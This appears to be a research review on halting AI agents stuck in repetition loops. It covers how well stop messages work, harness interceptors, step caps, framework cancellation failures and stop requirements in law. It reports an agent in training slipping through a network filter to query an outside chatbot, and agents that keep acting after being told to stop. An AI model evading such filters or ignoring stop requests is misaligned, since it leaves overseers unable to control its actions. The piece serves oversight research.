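The harness can also interrupt by cancelling the output, adding the message and starting a new request. This normally discards the partial text, which Wu and colleagues consider a drawback because useful reasoning is lost. If the model was stuck in a text loop, discarding the text mostly helps. But it also ends the loop before the model reads the message, so a good response doesn't show that the message would have ended the loop. Keeping the partial text is harder. Qwen3, for example, allows only one block of reasoning per answer and often lost the correct format when Wu and colleagues inserted a user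 message in the middle of it.

In an action loop, new text can enter the agent's context at every step. Joshi describes a stop request that goes ahead of all queued messages and names its sender, whereas a keystroke alone gives no reason for stopping. With such a request, the wait is at most the time needed to finish the current output and any tool run that the harness doesn't cancel. The agent has failed to respond only if it starts a new output with the message in its context and continues the loop anyway.

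### Why a loop might weaken a message

One argument starts from the near-zero entropy of a loop. Suppose the log-odds that an agent repeats its last action are z, and a stop message lowers them by d, whatever the agent was doing before. The chance that it does something else is

1 / (1 + exp(z − d))

If d = 6, an agent with z = 2 changes its behaviour 98% of the time, and an agent with z = 10 does so only 2% of the time. Chen and Wang measured log-odds between 6 and 18 for the tokens of long text loops, so a message strong enough to change a working agent's behaviour could be far too weak to change a looping agent's.

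A second argument concerns attention, which looping models concentrate on their own recent repetitions. Suppose an attention head gives each of N repeated steps the score a and the message the score b. The message's share of the attention is

exp(b) / (exp(b) + N·exp(a))

If the scores are equal, the message's share of the attention is 1/3 after two repetitions and 1/41 after forty. To get half of the attention after forty repetitions, the message would need a score 3.7 points higher (the natural logarithm of 40). A real model has many heads, and some may attend to instructions regardless of how much other text there is.

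Some evidence also suggests that patterns can override instructions. In one of the tasks in *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the prompt contained a repetitive pattern and an instruction to break it. All the models did poorly. Among the larger ones, only versions of GPT-4 and one version of GPT-3 ever succeeded. The smallest models often did slightly better, perhaps because they were worse at picking up the pattern. However, *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that a single solved example made the largest versions of Google's PaLM better at this task. These models are now very old. More recently, Camassa and Shiller (2026) found that models can switch from following an instruction to following a pattern after repeated examples that contradict the instruction, according to a summary in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026).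 A model's scores on standard benchmarks were a poor predictor of how easily it switched.

An agent may fail to stop even when it is trying to. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an agent that tried to give up on its task but kept restating its intention, and was still writing "I am giving up" at turn 71. If a stop message only makes an agent announce that it will stop, the agent could keep running in the same way.

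### Why a new message might work anyway

The entropy argument has a gap, because the next token is predictable only in the present context, and a message changes that context. A model that reads "2 + 2 =" is almost certain to write "4". If the user adds "answer in Roman numerals", it is probably just as likely to write "IV". The calculation above assumed that d is the same for every agent, and nobody has measured whether it is.

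A new message is also the most recent text in the context, so the agent doesn't have to find it among older steps. The message interrupts the repeating pattern too. After forty rounds of call and result, induction heads can copy what followed earlier results, but the context has no example of what follows a stop message.

In their own experiment, Goworek and Dubossarsky found that one later sentence can override an earlier instruction, even without repetition. They told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, for instance "letter" as "mouse", and then had it complete sentences such as "The cat chased the tiny gray ...". Averaged over 870 word pairs, the instruction raised the probability of the redefined word ("letter" in this example) from 0% to 59%. Adding one sentence that used "mouse" in its ordinary sense made "mouse" the preferred completion again, although the sentence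 didn't mention the instruction. This should help a new stop message take effect, but it also suggests that an agent's later actions can override an instruction it received at the start.

A correction message can also remove the cause of a loop by supplying missing information. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which reasoning models were given questions with a missing premise. The models often detected a possible problem early but kept returning to the same doubts and hypotheses, writing two to four times as many tokens as usual. Supplying the missing premise might end such a loop more reliably than telling the model to stop looping.

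### Predictions for old and new messages

These arguments lead to different predictions depending on where the message is. The predictions are inferences from the mechanisms, and no experiment has tested them on agents in a loop.

If an agent's first prompt contains the standing instruction "stop after three failed attempts", the agent probably becomes less likely to obey it as the loop grows. Every attempt after the third adds an example of disobeying the instruction and puts more text between the instruction and the end of the context. Compaction may also delete the instruction. The decline might be slow, because looping models still give much of their attention to the first few tokens of the context. Some failures to stop would be counting errors, because the agent must also count its failed attempts correctly.

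Sending an agent the same message after loops of different lengths would help settle the disagreement over whether repeated steps weaken the effect of a new message. If they do, the message should work less often after forty repetitions than after four. Loop length should make little difference to the next output if the message's effect depends instead on its recency and novelty.

Now suppose the agent reads the message and repeats its action once more. The message is no longer the latest text, and the context contains an example of ignoring it. The agent should therefore become less likely to stop with each further repetition. If h_j is the chance that it stops at the j-th step after the message, given that it hasn't stopped before, the chance that it stops within n steps is

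1 − (1 − h_1)·(1 − h_2)· … ·(1 − h_n)

If every h_j is 50%, the agent stops within five steps 97% of the time. If h starts at 50% and halves with each step, the figure is 70%, and waiting forever raises it only to 71%. In the second case, most agents that obey would do so at the first step, so a supervisor would gain little by waiting. Repeating the same reminder might not help much either, since "call, result, reminder, call" can itself become a pattern.

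### Telling a looping agent to stop

*RADAgent* (Guo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a stop message on looping agents. In this system, an open model with 30 billion parameters processes DNA data from 476 crayfish in 16 steps. When the model repeats an identical tool call, the harness sends a message telling it to stop using tools and write the required summary. The harness sent this message 14 times, and the loop ended in 12 cases. In the other two, the agent continued until it reached the cap on tool calls, which is 200 by default.

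A looping agent can therefore obey a stop message, and this one usually did. The 95% confidence interval is 57% to 98%, and the uncertainty is greater than that because the 14 cases came from only six sessions. After the loop ended, eight of the 12 steps succeeded and four failed, including all three in which the agent was assembling the DNA fragments into a catalogue.

Guo and colleagues had no comparison group of real looping agents that received no message. They did run the harness with two simulated models, one programmed to loop until it received the message and the other to loop regardless. These runs test only the harness, because the simulated models' responses were fixed in advance.

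The message may also have been unusually easy to obey. Guo and colleagues attribute the loops to the model's inability to tell when a task is complete, and in six other cases the model used up its 200 calls although the required files already existed. In those cases, writing a summary would have been the correct next action. An agent told to stop halfway through its work would instead have to leave the task unfinished.

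### Telling a looping agent to try something else

Correction messages worked less well in *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026), which deals with small models that operate a desktop computer. Lee and Choi write that once an agent is in a loop, requesting one new action from the same context "often reproduces the same failed action", but they give no figure for this.

They do give figures for a more explicit message, which the harness sent when Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B was in a loop. The message listed the actions to avoid, suggested a direction and required the agent to change approach in its next action. The agent repeated exactly the same action in 61.5% of cases, and 92.8% of recovery attempts failed. The message may still have helped somewhat, because it is unknown how often the agent would have repeated the action without it. The average success rate on 361 desktop tasks was 37.0% with these messages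 and 35.3% without them.

Lee and Choi also tested feedback in a situation that does not necessarily involve a loop. When the agent declared its task complete, a second check by the same model could reject the claim and explain why. After a rejection, the agent declared the task complete again in 73.4% of cases. The two messages require different responses, so the rates are not directly comparable. Still, this model was evidently bad at acting on written feedback in general, so it is risky to attribute the 61.5% rate to the loop.

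In their own method, the harness samples four candidate actions, removes those that match the loop and has the model choose among the rest, so it doesn't rely on the agent's compliance. All four candidates were different in 47.7% of cases and identical in only 8.4%, so the model's next action was far from fixed, at least at a temperature of 1 and with a recovery message in the prompt. In 83.9% of cases all four were the same type of action, so they mostly differed in details such as where to click. With this filter and a similar check on claims of completion, the success rate rose to 38.8%. The harness doesn't let the agent finish while it is recovering from a loop, so the experiment can't show whether the agent would have obeyed a stop message.

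Chen and colleagues tried adding a written reflection whenever Qwen3-8B got stuck. The share of runs with a loop hardly changed (57.3% without reflection and 55.3% with it). But a run counts as looping from its first repeated call, and the reflection presumably came after that, so this share could barely improve even if reflection helped. The number of steps is more informative, because runs should have become clearly shorter if reflection had ended many loops early. The average only fell from 15.0 steps to 14.6.

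### Handing control to another model

*Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that responds to a loop by having another model act in place of the looping one, without giving the looping model any instructions. The default agent, Jev, is a fast model that picks an action from a list without writing any reasoning. If Jev proposes an action it has already taken twice in the same observed situation, the harness discards the proposal. A language model then chooses up to two actions before Jev resumes.

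The table shows the share of tasks completed in a game of finding and fetching objects (MapReader), a cooking game (TextWorld) and simulated housework (ALFWorld). In the third column, the harness blocks repeated actions but Jev still makes every choice. In the last two columns, GLM-5.3 helps either at random moments or when Jev repeats itself.

| Test | Jev alone | Repeats blocked | Help at random | Help after repetition |
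|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapReader | 39% | 62% | 74% | 99% |
| TextWorld | 54% | 66% | 75% | 86% |
| ALFWorld | 78% | 83–89% | 96–98% | 99% |

The random control is a strength of this work. In the first two tests, the language model took almost the same number of actions per task under both arrangements, so the amount of help doesn't explain the difference. (Yu and colleagues did not manage to match the amounts in ALFWorld.) But the timing may not explain all of the difference, because random help came one action at a time, while help after repetition came two actions at a time.

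Few repeated actions remained in MapReader when repeats were blocked, fewer than with help from GLM-5.3's counterpart, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. However, 38% of the tasks still failed. Agents evidently don't learn what to do instead from having a repeated action blocked.

The experiment gives little evidence about whether Jev responds to messages, because Jev received none and could only choose from the list. It does show that a model can be given a record of a loop without getting stuck in it. The assisting model was given the same history of repeated actions and usually made progress, as the larger teacher model often did when given its student's looping text.

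### How many loops would have ended anyway

An agent that leaves its loop after a message may have been about to leave it anyway. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs on desktop and web tasks in which nobody intervened. The agents corrected 725 of the errors (52%). The median correction took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, but the slowest took 78.

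Duan, Jia and colleagues count repeated actions that stall progress as errors. In one example, an agent keeps switching between two product pages although it already knows which product fits the budget, then selects the right one on its own. A message sent just before that selection would have looked effective. But they don't report loops separately, and their 52% recovery rate is probably too high for loops, since other researchers found that agents rarely recover from action loops.

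They also built a method that predicts, when an error occurs, whether the agent will correct it. It identified 59% to 75% of the errors that the agent did not correct, depending on the agent's model. They did not test whether intervening in those cases would have helped.

In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) did intervene, and on a much larger scale. At Meta, an observer model checks coding agents at regular intervals while they work. If it detects a problem, the harness adds a message with advice to the agent's context. For instance, an agent that keeps rereading an unchanged file is told to use the content it already has. Another model then judges from the next 15 steps whether the agent recovered. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published counts.

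| Problem | Recovered, runs with one message | Recovered, runs with several | Recovered, all runs | Runs with several messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loops | 94% | 74% | 80% | 71% |
| Failed tool calls | 92% | 88% | 90% | 37% |
| Departing from the request | 88% | 79% | 83% | 47% |

Over all runs, looping agents had the lowest recovery rate, and they received several messages far more often than other agents. In runs with only one message, looping agents had the highest recovery rate, which seems to contradict the idea that loops reduce responsiveness. But an agent that recovers after the first message may never need a second, so these runs over-represent loops that were easy to end.

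This is the best available evidence that loops are harder to correct than other problems, but it is weak. The messages and the test for recovery both differed between problems, and some later messages may have addressed a new problem in the same run. In a sample of agents that didn't recover, 37% had ignored the advice, while others had failed for reasons such as broken tools or difficult merge conflicts.

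The recovery rates also have no comparison group without messages. Nanda and colleagues mention that advice sometimes arrived after the agent had recovered. In a separate experiment, they withheld the messages from a random group of runs. The observer found problems in 18.6% of its checks in that group and 15.1% in the group that received messages. The messages therefore had an effect, but the figures combine all problems and include the first occurrence of each, which no message could have prevented.

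### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to send the same stop message to the same agent with and without a preceding loop. Such an experiment needs four groups. Let L₁ be the share of looping agents that stop within a fixed number of steps after the message, and L₀ the share that stop within the same number of steps without one. N₁ and N₀ are the same shares for agents that are not looping. The loop changes the effect of the message by

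E = (L₁ − L₀) − (N₁ − N₀)

Suppose 60% of looping agents stop with the message and 30% stop without it, while 70% of non-looping agents stop with the message and 5% stop without it. The stopping rates with the message differ by only 10 points, but the message raises the rate by 30 points for looping agents and 65 points for non-looping agents, so E is −35 points.

The existing results can't fill in this formula. Guo and colleagues measured something like L₁ for one model. Duan, Jia and colleagues measured recovery without messages, but for all kinds of errors together. Munirathinam measured N₁ in server experiments, but for other models and with a different message in a different place. In Guo and colleagues' study, 12 of 14 loops ended after the message, while only 28 of Munirathinam's 120 working agents stopped. This is probably because Guo and colleagues' message often reached agents with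 nothing left to do, while Munirathinam's interrupted a task, rather than because looping makes agents more obedient.

Comparing ordinary runs that loop with ones that don't wouldn't isolate the effect of looping either, because loops are more common in difficult tasks and long contexts, which could themselves affect whether the agent obeys. Researchers could address this with Chen and colleagues' method of editing an agent's history. They could take a run with ten identical calls and make a second version that replaces nine of them with varied steps of the same total length. They would then add the stop message to half the copies of each version and let the agent continue. Distinguishing a stopping rate of 60% from one of 80% takes about 80 independent runs per group, and estimating E takes more. For action loops, the method requires control over the harness but no access to the model's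 weights, so it would also work with closed models.

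## Stopping the agent from outside the model

An operator who has an external stop doesn't need to know whether a loop weakens the effect of stop messages. But an external stop takes several steps, and any of them can fail. Someone or something has to notice the problem. The harness then has to stop sending requests to the model, stop starting tool calls, and end the processes that tools have already started. Finally, someone has to deal with the emails, payments and other actions that have already left the system.

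### Ending the run in the harness

The harness that Munirathinam tested in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* enforces the halt notice instead of relying on the model to obey it. An interceptor scans every tool result for the fixed string that opens the notice. If it finds the string, it ends the run before the model can take another turn.

With the interceptor, all 120 runs of the simulated task by the six models stopped, compared with 28 of 120 without it. Agents made no tool calls after the notice with the interceptor, and a total of 195 without it.

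The result of 120 out of 120 follows from the design. Once the string arrives, nothing the model writes can affect whether the run continues, so a model that never obeys produces the same result as one that always does. Munirathinam therefore treats the figure as a check that the software works, including when a model requests several tool calls at once, rather than as a finding about the models.

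The interceptor had no false alarms in 60 runs without a notice. That result is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 6%, and real tool results are more varied than simulated ones. The interceptor would presumably halt an agent that read a web page explaining the notice, and an attacker who could write to an agent's tool results could presumably halt it too.

The interceptor acts only when a tool result arrives, so it can't end a text loop or a tool call that hangs. It doesn't detect loops, so someone still has to send the notice. It also has no effect on programs that run outside the harness.

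### What happens during the delay

If an agent makes a tool call every s seconds and a stop signal takes D seconds to arrive, the agent makes about D/s more calls. An agent that makes a call every 6 seconds makes 20 more calls during a two-minute delay.

Stopping an agent from outside can take hours. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) summarises OpenAI's own report on an incident on 20 September 2026. An agent in training used a gap in its network filter to send questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the training run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. Almost all of the delay came after someone had seen the alert. The agent was not in a repetition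 loop, so the incident only illustrates response time, but a loop making one call every 6 seconds would make 1,500 calls in two and a half hours.

Automatic limits can act sooner. Suppose that at step 41 of its run, an agent starts paying the same refund every 6 seconds. A supervisor notices after 10 refunds, and the stop takes effect two minutes later, after another 20. The table shows what would happen with one additional limit in place.

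| Additional limit | Refunds the model requests | Refunds paid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Cap of 100 steps | 30 | 30 |
| Cap of 50 steps | 10 | 10 |
| Run ends at the third identical call | 3 | 2 |
| One-time identifier for each refund | 30 | 1 |

A step cap limits the length of the whole run, so a loop that begins early can continue for more steps before the cap stops it. A duplicate-call check detects the repetition itself, but it misses calls that differ slightly, for instance if the agent rewords the note attached to each refund. Checks that also compare results, as OpenClaw's does, could miss this loop too, because each refund may return a new confirmation number.

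If an action has a one-time identifier, such as "refund for order 417", the software won't perform it twice. This prevents the most harm in the example, but the model keeps looping and using tokens until something else stops it. Combining an identifier with a duplicate-call check or a cap therefore makes sense.

Caps also need careful implementation. Joshi warns that some paths through a harness may continue the run without advancing the step counter, so the run never reaches its limit. A step can also involve more than one request to the model. When the model provider was overloaded, Joshi's harness made three attempts in each of six rounds, for a total of 18 requests. Spending can exceed its cap if the harness checks the cap only after a reply, since tools may cost money as well.

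A low step cap halts legitimate work. An agent that checks on a 90-minute software build once a minute uses 90 steps waiting. If the rest of the job takes 15 steps, a cap of 100 ends the run just before the agent finishes. The duplicate-call check in the table would end the run the third time the agent checked the build. For tasks like this, the harness could pause at the limit and let the user decide whether to continue, if the user is available.

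### Testing the stop button

Joshi sets out conditions that a stop in a harness should meet. After the harness accepts the stop, it should start no tools and send no new requests to the model. It should withdraw any open requests for approval, so that a late click on "Allow" has no effect, and stop any helper agents that the main agent started. It should later give the model only accurate information about the interruption, and its process should run its closing routines and exit with the correct code. To meet the first condition, the harness has to check for a stop each time before it starts a tool or sends a request to the model. If it checks only once per step, a tool can start between the stop and the next check.

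The test replaces the model with a scripted stand-in that can hold a request open. The tester presses stop before a request goes out, while an answer is arriving, while an approval request is open, during a slow start-up or closing routine, while a tool is running, and during the wait before a retry. Because some failures depend on exact timing, the tester repeats the approval and slow-routine cases thirty times each. After each stop, the tester checks that no new tool or request has started and that no process is still running.

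Joshi's harness, Crewroom, passed its tests for blocking new work, withdrawing approvals and stopping helpers, although one stop test failed once in ten grouped runs for no known reason. Crewroom did not meet the other conditions when a user ran it for a single task from the command line. In all three attempts, pressing Ctrl-C during a 30-second command immediately produced the result "aborted before completion", but the command still ran to completion, and the harness exited after about 30 seconds with the code that normally means success.

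A timeout failed in a similar way. The harness reported that a command with a three-second limit had timed out, but the command ran to the end and kept the harness occupied for 45 seconds. An on-screen message that a command has stopped is therefore not proof that it has. These results come from one harness, tested by its own developer, so they don't show how common the problem is.

One remedy is to end the whole process group, which is the command together with the processes it started. But harnesses often need to keep some background work running, so they have to track which processes belong to the run the user is stopping. Without such a record, a stop would miss processes like Ash's endless background scripts. Joshi also warns that a leftover crash marker can make a harness restart and resume work that the user deliberately stopped. If the model was looping, it would resume with the repetitions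 still in its context.

### Stops in agent frameworks

Many developers don't write their own harness but use a framework, a software library that supplies the agent loop along with approval requests, cancellation and timeouts. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan tests whether these controls actually prevent actions. The tests use four safety clauses:

1. While a run is waiting for a person's decision, no action that is subject to approval takes place.
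2. An action that the person rejects never takes place.
3. When a run resumes, each action takes place at most once.
4. After the caller has seen a cancellation or timeout, no further action of the run takes effect.

An action counts as done once the tool can no longer revoke it, for example when the tool hands over an email for delivery. Khan wrote small test programs that record this moment in a log. The programs contain no language model because the controls are part of the framework. In the table, "yes" means the framework allowed the unwanted action.

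| Framework | Action during an approval pause | Repeated action after resuming | Action after cancellation | Action after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | yes | yes | yes, in threads | yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | yes | no | yes, in threads | no |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | yes | no | yes, in threads | yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | yes | no | yes, in threads | no |
| CrewAI | no approval before actions | not tested | yes, in threads | timeout reported only after the action |
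| LangGraph.js | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The approval failures happen because frameworks can run several branches of a workflow at once, and an approval request pauses only its own branch. In one demonstration, a LangGraph workflow asked for approval in one branch and sent a web request from another. The web request arrived 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection.

Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph. During the pause for approval, LangGraph carried out all 577 actions it had scheduled in the same step as the approval request but in a different branch. It carried out none of the 363 actions that came after the request in the same branch, and none of the 331 due in later steps of other branches. Responding faster wouldn't prevent actions in the same step, because LangGraph finishes that step before anyone can answer.

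Repeated actions after resuming have a different cause. Both versions of LangGraph rerun the interrupted part of the workflow from its beginning, so an email sent just before the approval request goes out again. LangGraph's documentation describes this behaviour. The three frameworks that passed save the completed work and don't rerun it.

For an agent in an action loop, cancellation matters most. Python frameworks can interrupt a tool written as an asynchronous function, which regularly hands back control while it waits, but not a tool that runs in a separate thread. The threaded tool's action may therefore take effect after the framework has reported the cancellation. In LangGraph.js, even asynchronous tools kept running. A LlamaIndex user independently reported a workflow that ran to completion after being cancelled or timing out. Khan found 13 relevant incidents in public bug trackers,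 including this one.

The frameworks differed most on timeouts. CrewAI made the caller wait past the deadline and reported the timeout only after the action had taken effect. OpenAI's framework doesn't allow its built-in timeout on a tool it can't interrupt, which is inconvenient but safe. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no timeout for a whole run, so Khan used the programming language's deadline function. In those two frameworks, therefore, it was a common workaround that failed, not a built-in control.

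### How often approval pauses leak

Khan then connected four live models to LangGraph and gave them three tasks on which models often request several tools at once. The models sometimes requested a consequential action, such as a transfer, in the same turn as a harmless lookup. GPT-4o did this in 133 of 300 runs, Llama 3.3 70B in 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 26 and DeepSeek in none. The action took effect during the approval pause in all 215 of these runs, out of 1,200 in total.

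This figure depends heavily on Khan's workflow design, which put the approval request in one branch and the consequential action in another. If the request had come directly before the action in the same branch, LangGraph would presumably have held the action back, as it did with all 363 such actions in the random workflows. Only the harmless lookup would have run during the pause. The 215 runs therefore show what happens when a developer expects one approval request to pause the entire agent.

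Exposure also depended strongly on the task, and was weaker in ordinary ones. Khan recorded GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks by other researchers. In 71 turns with at least one consequential action, neither model added a harmless lookup. GPT-4o requested two or more consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 such turns, and Claude never did. When Khan chose tasks that require two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs.

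### A gate in front of every action

*Stop Means Stop* proposes a separate program, SoundGate, that has to admit each action before a tool performs it. The tool submits an identifier for the run, a key for the action, and whether the action needs approval. SoundGate then goes through these checks in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses the action.
2. If it has already released an action with this key in this run, it refuses the action as a duplicate.
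3. If a person has rejected the action, it refuses it.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action.

A thread that survives cancellation can keep computing, but SoundGate rejects actions the thread submits. Other branches can still read data while an action waits for approval.

With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 runs with live models leaked. Like the interceptor's perfect score, this mostly follows from the design, since the tool doesn't act until SoundGate releases the action. Khan also checked whether SoundGate interferes with legitimate work. In 20 customer service conversations with automatic approval, it released all 20 actions the agent submitted, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds.

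SoundGate only works if every tool that affects the outside world goes through it, a condition Khan calls complete mediation. Connecting a tool takes only about 20 lines of code, but a developer has to find every such tool, and one forgotten tool can act unchecked. Operators can guard against this by having the operating system block all network connections from the tools except the one to SoundGate, so that a forgotten tool fails with an error. Tools that write to shared files or communicate with other local programs need separate restrictions. If SoundGate is unavailable, tools must not act, so an outage halts legitimate actions too.

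Protection against duplicates depends on giving each action its own key, which must stay the same whenever the agent or framework attempts that action again. The developer can build the key from the purpose of the action, such as "refund" plus the order number. Another method is to derive it from the tool's inputs, but then a looping agent that rewords a note in those inputs would get a new key each time. An identifier that the framework assigns to each call may also change with every attempt, in which case SoundGate recognises no duplicates. If the key is too general, SoundGate refuses a legitimate second refund on the same order. Khan tested repetitions by frameworks, so the protection against a looping model is an inference from the same rule.

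### Actions that have already happened

None of these controls can undo an action that has taken effect. Some actions have several stages, such as a card payment in which the payment service first reserves the money and then collects it. If a person approves the reservation but rejects the collection, the reservation remains until someone cancels it. *Stop Means Stop* treats each stage as a separate action with its own key and leaves reversing completed stages to other software.

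To clean up after a loop, the operator needs to know what the agent did. Joshi recommends writing every call with side effects to a log before the tool starts. If the harness crashes before it records a result, it can mark the call "outcome unknown, check before repeating" when it restarts. In the refund example, the operator could compare the log with the payment service's records.

Perez lists six places where someone can halt an agent, and each leaves gaps. Stopping the model's output doesn't cancel instructions the harness has already received. If the operator cuts off one tool, the agent's program may try another. If the program's server shuts down, someone can restart the program on a different one. Stopping the servers that run the model leaves pending tool calls in progress. Someone can also withhold the processors or cut the power, but a power cut may corrupt the logs the operator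 needs for the clean-up. None of these halts undoes messages already sent or payments already made.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give human overseers a stop button that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". The organisation that uses the system assigns the overseers, and no public authority has the power to press the button itself. Perez points out that the Act doesn't define a safe state. Stopping an agent immediately may be unsafe, for example if it has deleted a customer record but not yet written the new version.

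Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain binding requirements for stopping. Three of these cover a system in operation: the EU AI Act, a South Korean law on intelligent information services, and Vietnam's AI law. Under the Korean law, heads of central government agencies can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, unless the operator has good cause to refuse. Vietnam's law requires developers and providers to respond to serious incidents by fixing, suspending or recalling the system, and lets authorities order a suspension when necessary. The other four cover services or particular uses, for example by requiring a company to stop offering a service.

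The main obstacle to stopping agents may be technical rather than legal. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm, and in about 80% of them nobody had stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible in principle but hadn't happened, the technical means were mostly missing in incidents with agents, while the legal or institutional means were mostly missing in cases of economic or informational harm. An agent's program and the model usually run on different companies' servers, but none of the forty instruments provides for halting an agent in several places at once.
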